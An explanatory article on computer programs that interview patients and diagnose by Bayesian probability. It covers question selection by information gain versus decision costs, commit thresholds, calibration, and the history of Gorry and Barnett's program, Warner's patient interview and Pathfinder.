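# AI systems that interview patients and diagnose by probability: question choice, calibration and handover to clinicians

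## How answers become probabilities, and what calibration means

In automated medical consultation, a computer program interviews a patient, works out which diseases could explain the complaint, and then names a diagnosis, recommends treatment or passes the case to a clinician. The program starts with whatever the patient reports first, chooses its own questions and tests, and revises the probability of each disease as the answers arrive. Gorry and Barnett described a program of this kind in 1968, and Pathfinder, begun in 1983, applied the same ideas to lymph-node disease. In many recent systems, a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce fluent language) conducts the conversation, and in some it also supplies the probabilities.

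A differential diagnosis is the list of diseases doctors still consider possible for a patient. Guan and Baral (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach for Medical Inquiry and Disease Inference*, divide the work of narrowing that list into inquiry, which is deciding what to ask next, and inference, which is calculating the probability of each disease from the answers so far. A diagnostic program also has to decide when to stop asking questions and what to do with the patient afterward.

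In this example, a patient has chest pain, and the program considers three explanations: reflux, in which stomach acid rises into the gullet; pain from the muscles and joints of the chest wall; and acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle that includes heart attacks. The figures are invented and should not be used to judge a real case. Before asking any questions, the program has a probability for each disease, called its prior. For each question, it also has likelihoods, which are the probabilities of each answer among patients with a particular disease.

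| | Reflux | Chest-wall pain | Acute coronary syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability of "yes" to question 1: does it burn after meals? | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability of "yes" to question 2: does exertion bring it on? | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

### From an answer to a posterior

The probability of a disease after an answer is its posterior, and Bayes' rule gives it:

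P(disease | answer) = P(disease) × P(answer | disease) / P(answer)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the patient says yes, exertion brings on the pain. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.06 for reflux, 0.06 for chest-wall pain and 0.08 for acute coronary syndrome. These add up to 0.20, the overall probability of a "yes". Dividing each product by 0.20 gives posteriors of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. The answer has moved acute coronary syndrome from the least likely diagnosis to the most likely.

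| Answer | Share of patients | Reflux | Chest-wall pain | Acute coronary syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns after meals: yes | 56% | 0.857 | 0.107 | 0.036 |
| Burns after meals: no | 44% | 0.273 | 0.545 | 0.182 |
| Exertion brings it on: yes | 20% | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| Exertion brings it on: no | 80% | 0.675 | 0.300 | 0.025 |

The posteriors for a question, weighted by how often each answer occurs, average to the prior. For coronary disease and the meal question, 56% of 0.036 plus 44% of 0.182 is 0.10, which is the prior. If a program calculates that a question will raise the probability of a disease on average, the calculation contains a mistake.

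Many clinicians prefer the odds form of the rule, because it needs only one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the answer in patients with the disease divided by its probability in patients without it. The odds of acute coronary syndrome start at 1 to 9. A "yes" to the exertion question has a probability of 0.8 in coronary patients and 0.133 in the others (the average over reflux and chest-wall pain, weighted by their priors), so the ratio is 6. Multiplying the starting odds by 6 gives 6 to 9, which is again a probability of 0.40.

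*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians, applies the same formula to the exercise electrocardiogram, a heart tracing recorded under exertion. The test is abnormal in about 70% of patients with coronary artery disease and 15% of patients without it, a likelihood ratio of 4.67. An abnormal result raises a patient's probability of disease from 0.30 to 0.67. For a patient with typical angina (a characteristic chest pain on exertion), the prior probability is 0.90. An abnormal result raises it only to 0.98, and a normal result still leaves it at 0.76. The probability after a test therefore depends on the prior as well as the result.

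The source of the priors therefore matters, and it differs a good deal between systems. Guan and Baral gave every disease the same prior in two of their datasets, because the data held no disease frequencies. Equal priors would raise the chest-pain patient's coronary posterior after "yes" to exertion from 0.40 to 0.73. Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026), in *ProbMedTOD*, asked a language model to estimate the probabilities, since their collection of patient notes was too small to represent a population. Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MoBayes*, counted them from about a million synthetic patient records where they could, and otherwise also asked a language model. Likelihoods are no easier to obtain. According to the primer, studies typically report how common a finding is among people with the disease but not among people without it, so half of the likelihood ratio is missing.

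After a second answer, the program repeats the calculation, using the old posterior as the new prior. The simplest method, naive Bayes, assumes that findings are independent among patients with the same disease. If the chest-pain patient denies burning after meals and reports pain on exertion, the probability of a coronary cause reaches 0.52. If the patient instead reports burning after meals and denies pain on exertion, it drops to 0.008.

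Independence is a strong assumption and, according to the primer, researchers seldom test it. Suppose the program asks whether exertion brings on the pain, then whether climbing stairs does, and every patient gives the same answer to both. The second answer adds no information, so the coronary probability after two yeses should stay at 0.40. Naive Bayes multiplies by the same likelihoods twice, which raises it to 0.78. Real findings overlap less than this, but counting the shared evidence twice still pushes probabilities too far towards 0 or 1.

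Guan and Baral also assume that each case involves only one disease. Otherwise the program would have to sum over every combination of diseases, and the number of combinations doubles with each disease added. The assumption gives the calculation the naive Bayes form, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of findings. Saley and colleagues make the same assumption. The model therefore cannot represent patients who have both reflux and a coronary blockage, a real combination in which the reflux can hide the blockage.

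### What a question is worth

With two questions available and time for one, which should the program ask? A popular answer comes from Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, who took Shannon's measure of uncertainty and applied it to the choice of experiments. The measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum is over the diseases, and entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, three equally likely diseases have 1.58 bits, and the chest-pain patient starts at 1.30 bits. A question's expected information gain is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after the answer.

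Entropy falls to 0.71 bits after a "yes" to the meal question and rises to 1.44 after a "no". The average, weighted by how often each answer occurs, is 1.03 bits, so the information gain is about 0.27 bits. The exertion question leaves 1.57 bits after a "yes" and 1.04 after a "no", for a weighted average of 1.14 and a gain of about 0.15. A program that maximises information gain therefore asks about meals.

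*CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark of simulated consultations for diagnosing co-occurring conditions, measured how many bits of information each question yielded. Questions from a decision tree fitted to training patients yielded 0.42 and 0.53 bits in two settings, while questions from the language model GPT-5.6 yielded 0.27 and 0.26. The benchmark reports gains measured after the answer instead of expected gains because, as noted above, naive Bayes overstates how much a question with several overlapping options can be expected to reveal.

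Lindley intended his measure for experiments that aim to gain knowledge about the world, and he distinguished that aim from reaching decisions. A program that interviews a patient with chest pain has to reach a decision, and one of its two possible errors is much worse than the other.

Suppose sending home a patient with acute coronary syndrome carries a loss of 100, and sending a harmless case to emergency care carries a loss of 5, for the wasted hours, needless tests and occupied bed. Correct decisions carry no loss. If p is the probability of acute coronary syndrome, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 100p, and sending the patient to emergency care has an expected loss of 5(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 5/105, or about 4.8%. Above that figure, the patient should go to emergency care, even when another diagnosis is more likely.

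*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the same pair of expected losses to test whether a model's actions follow from its stated beliefs. In medicine, the rule goes back to Pauker and Kassirer in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. With B = 100 and H = 5, the threshold is 1/21, the same 4.8%. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* widens the definition beyond treatment to include referral to a higher level of care, which is the decision here.

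Physicians' real thresholds can be this low. According to the primer, many physicians would start blood thinners at a 5 to 10% chance of pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) if the patient could not have the definitive test. This implies they consider a missed embolism 9 to 19 times as bad as needless treatment.

Value of information is the average reduction in expected loss from asking a question, before subtracting the penalty for asking it. Without asking anything, the program does best by sending every patient to emergency care, with an expected loss of 4.5 per patient. If it asks the meal question, it sends home the patients who say yes, whose coronary risk is 3.6%, and refers the rest, which reduces the loss to 3.8. If it asks the exertion question instead, it sends home the patients who say no, whose risk is 2.5%, which reduces the loss to 2.6. The exertion question is therefore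 the better one to ask, even though it is less informative, because it reduces the loss by 1.9 units and the meal question reduces it by only 0.7.

| Per 1,000 patients | No question | Meal question | Exertion question | Both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Sent to emergency care | 1,000 | 440 | 200 | 516 |
| Of these, harmless cases | 900 | 360 | 120 | 420 |
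| Coronary cases sent home | 0 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Expected loss per patient | 4.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

With either question alone, the system misses 20 coronary cases in every 1,000 patients, but it sends 440 patients to emergency care using the meal question and 200 using the exertion question. Most of the information from the meal question helps distinguish reflux from chest-wall pain, and patients with either condition can go home.

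In the column for both questions, the meal question has no value once the patient has said yes to exertion. It would still provide 0.24 bits of information, but the patient goes to emergency care whatever the answer. After a "no" to exertion, its value is about 0.13 units. That small benefit depends on patients who answer no to both questions, whose coronary probability is 5.1%, just above the 4.8% threshold. A slight error in any prior or likelihood would reverse the decision for all 316 of them.

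Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the idea into a stopping rule. The program subtracts a penalty for the patient's time and patience from each question's value, asks the question with the highest positive remainder, and acts when no remainder is positive. If the penalty is 0.2 units, the program should ask about exertion and then stop. They tried the rule with language models on a mixture of guessing animals and diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real doctor–patient chats. With a small penalty per question, it scored 14.14 units, against 11.49 for the best rule that stops at a fixed level of confidence. A correct diagnosis earned 10 units whichever disease it was, so the experiment shows a program weighing a medical task against a game but provides little evidence about weighing a heart attack against heartburn.

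Other researchers have kept information gain but changed how they compute it. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) warns that choosing tests by entropy can favour those that leave a confident belief in place, even a wrong one, over those that challenge it. It instead scores a test by how far the result would move the belief in either direction, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The two scores have the same average under exact Bayesian arithmetic, and Guan and Baral got very similar results from both. The averages differ when a program's posteriors don't average back to its prior, which can happen when they are rough estimates. Neither score accounts for how harmful each of the two errors would be.

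Those costs are also the weakest part of the decision-theoretic case, because somebody has to set them and the ranking of questions depends on the values chosen. If an unnecessary trip to emergency care cost 2 units instead of 5, the threshold would be 2.0%, no single answer would bring the chest-pain patient below it, and both questions would be worthless, although their information gain would be unchanged. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that costs differ between patients, and in their version of the formula a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much as the average has a threshold twice as high. They also report that clinicians have not widely adopted the original model, because its thresholds looked implausibly far from those seen in practice. A program that maximises information gain still involves a choice of costs, because the action it then takes on the patient implies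 some ratio between the costs of the two errors, even if nobody set one explicitly.

Pauker and Kassirer extended their model in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) with two boundaries: a testing threshold, below which a test is pointless because the clinician would withhold treatment whatever the result, and a test-treatment threshold, above which the clinician should treat without testing. A question can therefore change the patient's treatment only when the prior probability of disease lies between them. If reflux stays twice as common as chest-wall pain and asking carries no penalty, the boundaries are coronary priors of 0.8% and 17.8% for the exertion question, and 2.4% and 13.0% for the meal question.

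All these calculations rely on myopic selection, which means choosing each question as if it were the last one before a decision. Nearly all systems use this shortcut because the number of possible question sequences grows exponentially, but it can fail. For a patient whose coronary prior is 0.6%, a "yes" to exertion raises the probability to 3.5%, and a "no" to the meal question raises it to 1.2%. Neither answer alone crosses the threshold, so a myopic program assigns both questions zero value and sends the patient home. The two answers together raise the probability to 5.5%, which does cross the threshold. For this kind of reason, Guan and Baral extended their search to several steps ahead, which takes more computation.

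### Committing to a diagnosis, or declining to

Many systems use a commit threshold instead of explicit costs. This is the posterior probability at which the program stops asking questions and names a diagnosis. In the typical version that Kesmen and colleagues describe, the program asks a minimum number of questions, then commits as soon as its leading disease reaches the threshold. If it reaches its question limit first, it abstains and names no diagnosis.

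Coverage is the share of cases in which the program commits to an answer, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) describe the general form, in which one function makes the prediction and another decides whether to release it or return "don't know". Raising the threshold for release trades coverage for accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their method guaranteed an error of at most 2% while answering for almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the top five guesses. The guarantee held with 99.9% probability, provided new images came from the same source as those used to set the threshold.

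The chest-pain program shows the same trade-off between coverage and selective accuracy. In this example, it asks about meals first and exertion second, and commits to a diagnosis at a threshold of 0.80. A "yes" to the meal question puts the probability of reflux at 0.857, so the program diagnoses reflux immediately. For the other patients, no disease reaches 0.80, and the program abstains. Coverage is 56% and selective accuracy is 85.7%. With a threshold of 0.88, the program also asks patients who answered "yes" about meals whether they have pain on exertion. A "no" raises the probability of reflux to 0.893, and only these patients receive a diagnosis. Coverage falls to 48% and selective accuracy rises to 89.3%.

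A clinic will naturally want to know a program's selective accuracy. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes its complement, selective risk, as the chance of a "silent" failure, an error in a prediction that the system has accepted and that nobody will therefore check. Both measures count all silent failures equally, however much harm they do. At the threshold of 0.80, the program gives a diagnosis to 560 of every 1,000 patients and is wrong about 80 of them. Of those 80, 60 have chest-wall pain and will come to little harm from an antacid, but the other 20 have acute coronary syndrome.

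The commit threshold also reverses the choice of question. The exertion question was the better one for deciding whom to send to emergency care. But if it is the only question the program asks, no disease ever rises above 0.675, so at a threshold of 0.80 coverage would be zero and the question would look useless. The commit threshold applies to the leading diagnosis, while the threshold for the dangerous diagnosis is based on the harm from each kind of error. If only the commit threshold is reported, readers can't tell how the program handles the dangerous diagnosis.

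### Calibration and discrimination

The 4.8% rule works only if about 4.8% of the patients given that probability have the disease. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to patients who have the disease than to those who do not. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

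Four versions of the chest-pain program illustrate the difference. Each sees the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have acute coronary syndrome, and applies the 4.8% threshold. Three versions ask the exertion question and use the same likelihoods, but their coronary priors differ. The first has the correct prior of 10%, the second has a prior of 40% from a heart ward, and the third has a prior of 0.6% from another population. The fourth version asks no questions and gives every patient a probability of 10%.

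| Program | Coronary probability after "yes" (200 patients) | After "no" (800 patients) | AUC | Sent to emergency care | Coronary cases sent home | Loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prior | 40% | 2.5% | 0.83 | 200 | 20 | 2.6 |
| Prior from a heart ward | 80% | 13.3% | 0.83 | 1,000 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Prior from a low-risk population | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0.83 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| No question asked | 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 1,000 | 0 | 4.5 |

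The three programs that ask the question have identical discrimination, because they rank the patients in the same order. Only one of them is useful, since another sends every patient to hospital and the third sends home every patient who is having a heart attack. The program that gives every patient a 10% probability is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of its patients have the disease, but it doesn't help distinguish those patients from the rest.

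The same thing happens with real models. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which other researchers had tested on 2 million patients. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham, so a comparison by AUC alone would slightly favour Framingham. But QRISK2 was well calibrated, while Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual cut-off of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and Framingham 206.

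Selective accuracy can also hide the problem. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that their method uses confidence scores only to rank cases, so the scores need not be true probabilities. A developer can therefore tune a cut-off on past cases and report excellent accuracy at a given coverage, even if the program's percentages are meaningless. This is harmless if the percentages only determine whether the program answers, but not if somebody compares them with a threshold based on the harms of different errors, or reads them out to the patient.

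Wrong priors are the simplest cause of poor calibration, and Van Calster and colleagues list others: models too complex for their data, measurements that differ between hospitals, and changes over time in who gets referred. The direction of the error is hard to predict. In one of their examples, researchers developed a model of obstructive coronary artery disease in patients with stable chest pain at 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the disease, and then tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The model's risks were too high and too extreme in Innsbruck, although the difference in prevalence alone would suggest they'd be too low. Re-estimating the model on the Innsbruck patients improved its calibration, but that took the records of 4,888 people whose diagnosis was already known, and even a basic calibration curve needs a few hundred such records.

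## Gorry and Barnett's program and Pathfinder: computers that choose the next question

By 1967, a working program did much of this arithmetic. Anthony Gorry, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote it with data and advice from Octo Barnett of Massachusetts General Hospital, and later built a similar program for acute kidney failure. Warner, Toronto and Veasy (1964), in *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease*, had reported an earlier Bayesian program that diagnosed heart defects present from birth as accurately as an experienced specialist, but a clinician had to collect all the findings before running it. Gorry's program started from a few findings and chose the remaining tests, which a doctor carried out before typing the results into a terminal.

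### Weighing a test against a mistake

Gorry and Barnett (1968), in *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, divide the program into an information structure, an inference function and a test selection function. The information structure holds the medical knowledge: the prior probability of each disease, the likelihood of each finding in each disease, the cost of each test, and a loss for each way of mistaking one disease for another. The other two parts contain no medical knowledge, so Gorry could switch the program from bone tumours to heart defects by giving it a different information structure.

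The inference function applies Bayes' rule after each result. It extends naive Bayes slightly by letting a doctor specify that two findings exclude each other in a given disease. Once one of them is present, the program sets the likelihood of the other to zero.

Some patients have findings that no single disease explains. Gorry (1967), in *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, gives the example of a severe cough and a sore ankle. The program sorts such findings into groups that could each be explained by one disease, and calculates separate probabilities for each group. Without this step, a program that treated a sore ankle as impossible in tuberculosis would rule out tuberculosis as the cause of the cough. The program first investigates the group whose possible diseases are most serious on average, weighted by their probabilities, so one finding that suggests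 cancer can take priority over several that suggest a cold.

The test selection function compares stopping now with doing another test. Let P(j) be the current probability of disease j, and L(i, j) the loss from diagnosing disease i in a patient who has disease j. Then:

loss from stopping = the smallest value, over all diagnoses i, of Σ L(i, j) × P(j), summed over j

loss from a test = cost of the test + Σ P(result) × loss from stopping after that result

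The program requests the test with the smallest loss and stops when every test would add more loss than it is expected to prevent. This is the value-of-information rule from the chest-pain example. Dong and colleagues gave language models essentially the same stopping rule in 2026.

Gorry's *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1967) shows how strongly the losses assigned to wrong answers can affect a diagnosis. In one simulated case, the program reached a probability of 0.76 for giant cell tumour and 0.24 for chondroblastoma, another bone tumour. Gorry had set a loss of 100,000 for calling a chondroblastoma a giant cell tumour and 1,000 for the opposite mistake. Diagnosing giant cell tumour therefore had an expected loss of 24,000, compared with 760 for chondroblastoma. The program diagnosed chondroblastoma, although the simulated patient had a giant cell tumour. When Gorry treated chondrosarcoma,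 a third tumour, as the serious one, the program diagnosed it in every simulated case after only a few tests.

The 1968 article gives a loss of 1,000,000 for calling a malignant tumour benign and 100,000 for the reverse, as quoted by Borst (1999) in a commentary also titled *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*. If a benign and a malignant tumour were the only two possibilities, the program would diagnose malignancy at any probability above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Gorry had no method for setting these losses, which require a common scale for missing a cold and missing a cancer. He pointed out that the patient, the doctor and society might each set them differently.

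### The trials of 1967

For his main trials, Gorry avoided the problem by treating all misdiagnoses as equally serious, at 100,000 units each, and counting each test as 1 unit. The program therefore always named the most probable disease. He tested it on 12 real patients with bone tumours and nine with suspected congenital heart disease. A pathologist provided the tumour diagnoses, and follow-up such as heart catheterisation or autopsy provided the heart diagnoses. He ran each case twice, once with every available finding and once with a few initial findings, after which the program selected tests.

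| | Bone tumours | Congenital heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses | 9 | 35, including a normal heart |
| Real cases | 12 | 9 |
| Tests per case, using every finding | 30 | 33 |
| Tests per case, with the program choosing | 16.7 | 12.8 |
| Most probable diagnosis correct, using every finding | 10 | 3 |
| Most probable diagnosis correct, with the program choosing | 10 | 3 |

In both fields, choosing tests one at a time cut the number of tests by about half or more without changing the number of correct diagnoses. The size of the reduction is less certain than the table suggests. Gorry's text gives 16.7 tests for the tumour patients, but his case-by-case figures average about 15. For the heart patients, he compared 5.8 tests with 33, a comparison that leaves out the seven tests that supplied the initial findings. He also conceded that the reduction hardly matters for bone tumours,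 because a radiologist reads nearly all the findings from one X-ray.

The program did poorly on the heart cases, although Gorry described the results as comparable to those with all the findings. When the program stopped, its leading diagnosis had an average probability of 0.82 but was right in only three of nine cases. One patient had an atrial septal defect, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. The program gave a different defect a probability of 0.96, which rose to 1.00 after all the remaining findings were added. Another patient had a normal heart, but the program's leading diagnosis was congenital mitral valve disease, at 0.67.

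The program made the same six mistakes when it had every finding, so choosing fewer tests does not explain most of these errors. Warner's program, using the same table of likelihoods, gave the same probabilities for these cases. This suggests that the errors came from the likelihoods, or from overlap between findings that neither program represented. In one case, though, the shorter sequence of tests lowered the probability of the patient's true diagnosis, transposition of the great arteries, from 0.20 with all the findings to less than 0.01.

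Nine cases are too few to estimate accuracy, and some of the wrong diagnoses were defects closely related to the correct ones. But the results do not support Gorry's suggestion that the program would do as well as experienced physicians. He based that suggestion on earlier comparisons between physicians and the programs of Warner and of Gwilym Lodwick, a radiologist who had supplied the bone tumour data, and never gave his own cases to physicians.

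The program did better on ten simulated patients with bone tumours, diagnosing nine correctly after an average of 17 tests. But Gorry generated those patients from the same likelihoods that the program used to diagnose them, so the results show that the software worked, but not whether the likelihoods describe real patients.

Borst found a related weakness in the 1968 article's results. The program gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.26 for diseases with ten or fewer cases, and 0.69 for diseases with more. He suggests that the difference may be due to chance, or that the likelihoods may have been better for common diseases because doctors had seen more cases of them.

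### A program that interviewed the patient

Homer Warner's group at the University of Utah had patients use the keyboard themselves. *A Sequential Bayesean Approach to History Taking and Diagnosis* (Warner, Rutherford and Houtchens, 1972) describes a program for patients arriving at a large general hospital. The program covered 134 diseases and 320 questions, and the average patient finished in less than ten minutes.

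Earlier automated interviews mostly used fixed branching, in which each answer determines the next question. Warner and colleagues objected that one atypical answer could send the patient down the wrong branch, so that the program never asked about the real problem. For example, a patient with a heart attack might feel pressure in the chest and answer "no" to a question about pain, and the program could then skip every other question about the heart. In a Bayesian program, a misleading answer lowers the disease's probability but leaves it on the list, and later answers can raise the probability again. The Utah program also asked every patient 50 key questions, whatever their earlier answers.

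The program displayed questions in small sets, and the patient typed the numbers of the questions whose answer was "yes". After recalculating the probabilities, it chose five more questions based on the two leading diseases. Two asked about symptoms much more common in one of the leading diseases than among patients in general. The other three had the largest likelihood ratios between the two diseases, so their answers would best distinguish the two. If a symptom was thought to be impossible in one of the two diseases, the program asked about it immediately, because a "yes", even a mistaken one, would rule that disease out.

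The program ended a line of questioning when a disease's probability passed 0.90, or when no remaining question had a likelihood ratio of at least 1.2 between the two most probable diseases. It then reset all the diseases to the same probability and moved on to the next key questions, which let it find several diseases in one patient. In a sample printout, the program suggests acute pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) and an enlarged prostate, and lists the answers that support each.

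The reset also discards the difference between common and rare diseases. A disease that starts at a probability of 1 in 134 needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,200 to reach 0.90. If the disease actually affects 1 in 10,000 of the hospital's patients, the same ratio gives a probability of only 11%. The program's 0.90 was therefore a threshold for ending a line of questions and should not be read as a 90% chance of disease.

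Warner and colleagues had estimated the likelihoods themselves but planned to replace their estimates with data from patients. The computer stored each patient's answers with the attending physician's discharge diagnosis, so the group could count how many patients with each disease had said "yes" to each question. The records grew by about 30 patients a day. The group was still comparing the program's histories with those taken by physicians when it published, so the article gives no figure for accuracy.

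### Pathfinder

Pathfinder helped diagnose lymph node diseases from what a pathologist saw under the microscope, rather than from a patient interview. Researchers at Stanford University and the University of Southern California, including the computer scientists David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, began the project in 1983. Pathologists often have to decide from a slice of lymph node whether a patient has cancer and, if so, which kind. Pathfinder covered more than 60 diseases, including 25 benign ones, and more than 140 features that a pathologist might report.

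Pathfinder selected each observation myopically, without planning later ones, as Gorry's program had in his trials. It recommended the feature whose value of information most exceeded the cost of observing it, and recalculated after each result.

Pathfinder's main advance over Gorry's inference function was a belief network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables that depend on each other. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. Naive Bayes counts the overlapping questions about exertion and climbing stairs twice. In a belief network, the designer can draw an arrow from the exertion question to the stairs question and record that anyone who says "yes" to the first will also say "yes" to the second. After a "yes" to exertion, a "yes" to stairs has a likelihood of 1 in every disease, so it leaves the coronary probability unchanged.

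Pathfinder's network sorted the features into groups. Features within a group could depend on each other, but the groups were independent once the disease was known. This limited how many probabilities the experts had to supply. Four yes-or-no features need four probabilities per disease under naive Bayes, and 15 if each can depend on all the others. If all 140 features could depend on each other, no expert could supply all the probabilities needed.

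Pathfinder's developers scored errors by their consequences. They gave each combination of the patient's disease and the action taken a utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is. A simplified example from 1993 divides lymph-node diseases into malignant and benign and expresses the utilities in dollars.

| | Treat as malignant | Watch without treating |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant disease | −$300,000 | −$800,000 |
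| Benign disease | −$100,000 | $0 |

In this example, failing to treat a malignancy makes the outcome $500,000 worse, and treating a benign disease makes it $100,000 worse. The patient should therefore have treatment if the probability of malignancy is above 100,000/600,000, or 16.7%. An error that leaves the patient on the same side of this threshold doesn't change the treatment decision, even if the program is wrong about which malignant disease it is. The developers warned that dollar figures like these are unsuitable for most medical decisions, including this one, and used them only to keep the example simple.

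### Looking more than one test ahead

The best possible strategy would plan every test in advance, depending on the results of the earlier ones, but this quickly becomes impossible. Gorry calculated that with ten tests that each have two possible results, a program has to consider 20 situations when it looks one test ahead, 5,760 when it looks three ahead, and 967,680 when it looks five ahead. For each situation, the program must update the probability of every disease and compare every remaining test.

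Looking even one test ahead took a lot of computation for a shared computer in 1967. If 20 tests with two results each were available for a heart patient, choosing one meant calculating 40 sets of probabilities for up to 35 diseases. Gorry therefore had the program look only one test ahead in his trials, and in the bone tumour trial it considered only the tests relevant to the most likely disease. He recognised that the second shortcut could exclude a useful test. For example, a doctor who thinks tuberculosis is unlikely may never order a chest X-ray, even though only the X-ray would make it look likely.

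He also tried setting aside tests that did not seem worth their cost, and reconsidering them only when the program had no other useful test. This cut the average number of situations considered from 243 to 150 for the bone tumours, and from 350 to 208 for the heart patients. But in one tumour case it turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. With the standard method, the program gave the patient's giant cell tumour a probability of 0.78. With the shortcut, it stopped at 0.26 and diagnosed chondroblastoma.

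A program that looks only one step ahead can also miss tests that are useful only together, as happened with the chest-pain patient whose coronary prior was 0.6%. With losses like Gorry's, the missed benefit can be far larger than the cost of the tests. Suppose disease A has a probability of 0.70 and disease B 0.30, and each of two independent tests is positive in 20% of patients with A and 40% of patients with B. One positive result raises the probability of B only to 0.46, so A remains the diagnosis, but two raise it to 0.63. Doing both tests would reduce the expected loss from 30,000 to 28,000, at a cost of 2 units, but a program that looks one step ahead would do neither.

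This helps explain why Gorry's program could stop while it was still quite uncertain. It ended one heart case after four tests, with the leading diagnosis at a probability of 0.62. If a misdiagnosis is counted as 100,000 times as bad as a test, almost any chance of correcting the diagnosis justifies another test. But when all misdiagnoses are equally serious, a single test has value only if one of its results would make a different disease the most probable. The program stopped because it found no such test, and it did not consider tests in pairs.

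Pathfinder had the same problem when a patient was deciding whether to have a lymph node removed. A biopsy is expensive and carries the risks of general anaesthesia, but it lets a pathologist observe about 100 microscopic features. A myopic program weighs the full cost and risk of the operation against the value of just one of those features, so it will rarely recommend a biopsy.

In 1993 Pathfinder's developers published an approximation for this kind of decision. It replaces each likelihood ratio with its natural logarithm, called the weight of evidence. Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and the patient should be treated if the total weight is high enough. In the simplified example, the patient has a 10% prior probability of malignancy and the treatment threshold is 16.7%. Treatment is therefore justified if the findings have a combined likelihood ratio above 1.8, or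 a total weight above 0.588.

An exact calculation would consider every combination of findings, and the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no feature added. The approximation uses the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many independent quantities roughly follows a bell curve. The program needs only the average and variance of each feature's weight in malignant disease and in benign disease. It adds these up to get a bell curve for each group, then calculates how often the total would exceed 0.588 in each. The work grows in proportion to the number of features.

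The developers tried this with eight features of follicles, which are round clusters of multiplying white cells. According to the approximation, the biopsy would lead to treatment for 92.3% of patients with a malignancy and 2.8% of those without one.

| | Expected outcome or value |
|---|---|
| No biopsy, patient watched | −$80,000 |
| Biopsy, all eight features observed, before its cost | −$36,000 |
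| Value of observing all eight features | $44,000 |
| Value of the best single feature | $25,000 |
| Cost of the biopsy | $30,000 |

By the myopic method, the biopsy isn't worth doing, because its best single feature is worth less than the operation costs. The approximation gives the biopsy a net benefit of $14,000 and the exact calculation gives $12,000, so both support doing it. This is one constructed decision, based on a network built from 48 patients' data, and it doesn't show how often the approximation would improve care.

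The method also solves a narrower problem than planning a whole interview. It compares making all the observations in a set with making none of them, which suits a biopsy because most of the cost comes before the pathologist sees anything. It requires two disease categories and two possible actions, and it can represent only some kinds of dependence between features. For other situations, the developers suggested ranking tests by their individual value, then evaluating the top two together, the top three, and so on. They said further studies were needed to show whether this would be much better than myopic selection.

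### Why few clinicians used them

Pathfinder led to a commercial program, Intellipath. By 1993, several hundred pathologists were using it and trainees were learning from it. But most diagnostic programs never became part of routine care, and Borst wrote in 1999 that acceptance by clinicians was still a problem.

One obstacle was that Gorry's program could not read an X-ray or a doctor's description of it. The user had to decide whether the tumour had destroyed the bone in a "geographic", "motheaten" or "permeated" pattern, choose among several types of margin, and enter each finding in the program's own terms. Two doctors who chose different terms for the same X-ray would get different probabilities. Borst repeats a complaint from 1972 that medicine lacked both standard definitions and large, reliable databases, so inconsistent terms affected the likelihoods as well as the input.

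All this took the doctor time at the keyboard, on top of examining the patient and writing notes. Borst considers response time important because physicians are always short of time, and says a program must also avoid silly questions and be able to explain its reasoning. Warner and colleagues had patients type their own answers, which saved the doctor some work, but this doesn't help with findings that only a doctor can observe. Keeping the knowledge up to date also took a lot of work. QMR, a large diagnostic program for internal medicine, took more than 35 person-years to build and maintain.

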